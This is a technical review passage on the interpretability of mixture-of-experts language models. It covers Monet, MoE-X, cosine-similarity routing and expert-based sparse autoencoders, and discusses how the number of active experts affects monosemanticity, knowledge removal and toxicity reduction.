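The large number of experts is somewhat misleading because they share the same neurons. In the horizontal model with 1.4 billion parameters, each layer has 512 × 16 = 8,192 distinct neurons, which is typical of a dense model with 2,048 dimensions. The 262,144 experts are different ways of connecting these neurons to the output. The model computes every neuron for every token and multiplies most of the results by zero, so it uses about 8% more computation than a comparable dense model.

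The router can't choose experts independently either. A head can't activate experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) without also activating (1, 2) and (2, 1), because it activates every combination of the first and second halves it selects. Monet also reuses each routing decision in four layers, so a label based on routing covers four sets of weights.

Monet's training includes a penalty that encourages each head to put most of its weight on one choice in each half. The largest weight averaged about 0.39 with no penalties, 0.50 at the strength Park and colleagues adopted, and 0.74 at the highest strength they tried. Average benchmark scores hardly changed, ranging from 0.502 to 0.510. A model with many active experts can therefore concentrate its routing with little loss of accuracy, but this comparison didn't test whether the experts became easier to interpret.

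### Removing knowledge from Monet

Park and colleagues tested whether they could remove a model's knowledge of a subject by deleting that subject's experts. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice as high as for any other, then retested the model on multiple-choice exams. Deleting the biology experts, about 2.5% of the total, lowered the biology score from 40.5% to 35.8%. Scores in most other subjects changed by less than two points.

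Guessing would give 25%, so in biology the model kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Its chemistry score fell from 29.6% to 24.1%, but the original score was already close to guessing. Deleting the history experts, 7.5% of the total, lowered its history score by only 2.1 points.

Other models suffered broader damage, but the comparison was uneven. No expert in OLMoE met the two-to-one rule, so Park and colleagues instead deleted the most active expert for each subject, which could easily be a general-purpose expert.

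The results for programming languages were much stronger. Park and colleagues measured how often at least one of 100 attempts solved a problem. Deleting the Python experts from a version of Monet trained on code lowered this rate by 30.6 points for Python and by an average of 1.1 points for five other languages. Deleting the PHP experts lowered the PHP rate by 26.6 points, but deleting the JavaScript experts, the largest group, lowered the JavaScript rate by only 9.1. Given the start of a Python function, the model without Python experts sometimes continued with shell commands or C-like code. The deletion may have reduced its tendency to write in Python more than its ability to solve the problems.

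They also deleted experts whose routing weights correlated with toxic text. Deleting 4.1% of experts reduced the rate of toxic output on provocative prompts from 93% to 77%, with no loss on general benchmarks. Deleting 14.4% reduced the rate to 56% with a small loss. One of the experts they identified as toxic responded to words for diseases, so this method can also remove harmless knowledge.

Monet performs slightly worse than a dense model. At about 4 billion parameters, its better version averaged 0.511 on eight benchmarks, while a dense model trained on the same data averaged 0.520. When the prompts included five worked examples, Monet averaged 0.550 and the dense model 0.567.

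### MoE-X: wide experts with few active neurons

Experts don't have to be tiny for a layer to resemble a sparse autoencoder. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, show that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one wide layer in which most neurons are off. Let z_i be the list of neuron values in expert i and W_i its output matrix. Then

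y = W_1(g_1 z_1) + … + W_N(g_N z_N)

and the terms for unselected experts are zero. Joining the matrices side by side and the lists end to end gives a single matrix multiplied by a single long list.

MoE-X uses N = 8, k = 2 and an expert width of 2,048 in its chess models. It changes the ordinary mixture-of-experts design in two ways. The experts' neurons use ReLU, so many of them output exactly zero, and the router estimates how many neurons will be active in each expert and picks the experts with the fewest.

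To avoid running every expert, the router estimates how many of each expert's neurons a token would activate. It treats the expert's input weights as random draws from bell curves, which gives the neurons' inputs a mean μ and a spread s for that token. The expected number of active neurons is the expert's width times Φ(μ/s), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If two experts each have 2,048 neurons, one with a μ/s of −1 would have about 325 active neurons and one with a μ/s of −1.5 about 137, so the router would select the second. This score explains why an expert ran, but not what its tokens have in common.

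Yang and colleagues tested the neurons on chess because the correct board position is always known. They trained models on written game records and checked 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. "Coverage" is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each property, averaged over all properties. "Reconstruction" measures how much of the board one can recover from neurons that are at least 95% precise.

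| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Ordinary experts, k = 2 of 8 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, upcycled from a dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X did best when it was upcycled from a trained dense model, but the version trained from scratch recovered less of the board than the dense model that trained for longer. Much of MoE-X's advantage therefore depends on upcycling. Yang and colleagues justify upcycling by noting that each expert trains on only k/N of the tokens, which is a quarter of them here. With He's settings for PEER, an expert would train on about one token in 8,000, so undertraining could explain some of PEER's poor score.

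Yang and colleagues instead suspect that the cause is the sub-keys, which link the experts' scores. In PEER, the scores of experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) add up to the same total as those of (1, 2) and (2, 1). If (1, 1) and (2, 2) both score highly, at least one of (1, 2) and (2, 1) must score as high as the lower of those two scores, even if that expert is irrelevant to the token.

Most of MoE-X's improvement over ordinary experts came from ReLU, which raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829. The special router added another 0.011. ReLU alone isn't enough, though, because it lowered the dense model's score from 0.608 to 0.581.

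Under the single-neuron argument, the number of features in the input sets a minimum number of active neurons, and it constrains k only when experts are very narrow. In the chess test, a full board has 32 pieces, so 32 of the 768 properties are true at once. A layer needs at least 32 active neurons to give each true property its own neuron. If each expert is a single neuron, k must be at least 32. MoE-X can meet this requirement with k = 2 because its two active experts together have about 166 active neurons on average.

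Yang and colleagues also trained chess models with k = 1, 2 and 4 and the same expert width. Interpretability scores rose with k, but so did the number of active neurons, and larger dense models also scored higher. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of k, but nor does it support the view that fewer active experts make neurons easier to interpret.

On ordinary text, a language model labeled 1,000 random neurons, and the labels were tested on new passages. The small MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small, and the medium MoE-X did better. Sampling neurons at random is fairer than searching for the best ones, but the medium MoE-X was also much larger than GPT-2 Small. Perplexity on web text was 19.42 for the small MoE-X, 18.36 for a model with ordinary experts, and 22.83 for GPT-2 Small, which used fewer active parameters.

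The choice of test matters. Monet did well when its designers deleted experts by subject, but poorly in the MoE-X paper's test, which looked for neurons that track chess pieces. A neuron that clearly meant "the king is in check" would score nothing on the chess test.

### Routing by cosine similarity

Another approach is to make the router easier to inspect. A linear router's scores depend on both the length and direction of each expert's vector, while cosine similarity depends only on direction. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's model with single-neuron experts, the router reduces each token to 64 numbers and compares them with a "centroid" for each expert. Each layer has 1,024 experts, and the router selects either 12 at once or four in each of three rounds, updating the token's vector after each round.

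The researchers labeled the experts by finding the words their output directions promote. About 15% were clear specialists, such as one that promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". About 65% were moderately polysemantic, although the researchers call their experts "monosemantic by construction". An expert with only one output direction can still promote several unrelated groups of words.

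The experts with clear specialties affected predictions as expected. Moving a token's 64 numbers towards the centroid of an expert for time words raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for". Blocking a single expert for place names lowered the probability of place names by 23% on relevant prompts, and replacing an expert's output direction lowered it by 46%.

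Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because only about 1% of the experts in a layer run at once, so a random one was probably already inactive. Blocking a different expert that did run would be a better comparison. Steering is also less precise than it sounds, because moving the token's position changes the scores of all 1,024 experts. Steering towards a time expert and a place expert in the same layer reduced the effect on time words from 567% to 41%, while combining the time expert with a number expert in another layer only reduced it to 513%.

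Similar interventions worked with a linear router, where raising one expert's score increased the probability of place names by 293%. Ternovtsii and Bilak claim that the advantage of cosine routing is that researchers can find experts by inspecting the centroids, without first running prompts through the model.

In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), the same researchers compared the two kinds of router in otherwise identical models, with N = 256, an expert width of 256 and k = 4 by the end of training. Three language models rated how coherent each expert's typical tokens were, and weren't told which router the expert came from. Cosine experts scored only 0.12 to 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. With both routers, about half the experts specialised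 in syntax, such as punctuation, suffixes and function words. Cosine routing may make experts easier to find, but it doesn't seem to make them more coherent.

### Sparse autoencoders with one or several active experts

The most direct comparisons of one active expert with several come from sparse autoencoders built as mixtures of experts. Mudide and colleagues' switch autoencoder sends each vector to a single expert. With 24,576 features divided among 16 to 128 experts, 5% to 10% of features had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in an ordinary autoencoder of the same size.

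Mudide and colleagues attribute the duplicates to k = 1 routing, which requires copying some features across experts because features can't be divided into groups that never occur together. With equal computation, their design still reconstructed vectors better than an ordinary autoencoder, and its features were about as interpretable.

Xu and colleagues recorded which experts ran on 1,500 past-tense verbs. With k = 1, the verbs were spread evenly over the experts, while with larger k a small group of experts handled most of them. Features within an expert also resembled each other more than features in different experts did. Xu and colleagues later found much less duplication with two or more active experts.

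Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that k can be too large. With k = 16, reconstruction was much worse when the autoencoder could keep only a few features. If it can keep only two, at most two of the 16 selected experts can contribute. This fits the argument that k should match the number of features when experts are small. Adding feature scaling removed most of this degradation, so the mismatch between k and the number of features was not the only cause.

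### When the meaning is in the combination

A k above 1 creates the risk that a combination of experts will mean something different from what each expert means alone. For example, expert A alone might mean "dog", expert B alone "cat", and the two together "bird". Neither expert then has a single meaning, even though the pair is unambiguous. This example comes from a reader's comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a 2026 status report on the forum LessWrong about language models built from tiny experts. The commenter argues that training to predict text encourages this, because a model can always lower its loss by encoding more meanings in combinations.

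The project builds on PEER and Monet and activates up to 12 experts per layer. Its author agreed that this allows for combined meanings and proposed looking for pairs of experts whose joint activity differs from what would be expected if they were independent. This test would also flag ordinary related features, such as "Paris" and "France", which often occur together, so someone would still have to check whether each flagged combination means something new.

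In this project, groups of experts have specialised in code, biomedical text and academic citations without being assigned these subjects. The author says that "interpretable by construction" is still an aim. The project has not yet shown that individual experts are monosemantic, that their labels explain what they compute, or that the design can perform competitively at scale. Each of its models has fewer than a billion parameters and was trained for less than a day on one or two GPUs.

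### Changing k early in training

Few of these designs isolate the effect of k. The clearest evidence comes from the matched models with 256 experts, which Ternovtsii and Bilak trained with different schedules for k. Some started with k = 1 and others with k = 2, and most switched to k = 4 in the third of eight passes through the data. "Purity" is the average similarity of an expert's 20 most typical tokens, measured with a separate language model. "Vocabulary spread" is lower when an expert handles a narrower range of tokens.

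| Router | k at the start | k at the end | Perplexity | Purity | Vocabulary spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 4 | 12.57 | 0.362 | 0.330 |
| Cosine | 2 | 4 | 12.52 | 0.326 | 0.384 |
| Linear | 1 | 4 | 12.45 | 0.361 | 0.366 |
| Linear | 2 | 4 | 12.57 | 0.325 | 0.416 |
| Cosine | 1 | 2 | 12.88 | 0.358 | – |

For each router, the models that ended with k = 4 have the same N, expert width and capacity, and differ only in k during the first two passes. Starting with k = 1 gave purer experts and narrower vocabularies with both routers, and the differences in purity were several times larger than the variation between training runs. This is probably because an expert that runs alone has to learn to be useful without the others. Ending training with k = 2 instead of k = 4 barely changed purity, but that comparison used only one run and also changed the active capacity.

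These measures describe which tokens reach an expert but not what the expert does with them. Ternovtsii and Bilak also found that a closely related similarity measure barely correlated with the ratings from language models. Vocabulary spread agreed with the ratings somewhat better, and starting with k = 1 also gave better results on it.

They also varied k in the finished models, which could have shown whether purer experts depend less on one another. But the model that ended training with k = 2 had a perplexity of 12.88 during training and 22.94 when they later tested it with k = 2. This unexplained gap makes the test's results for small k hard to trust.
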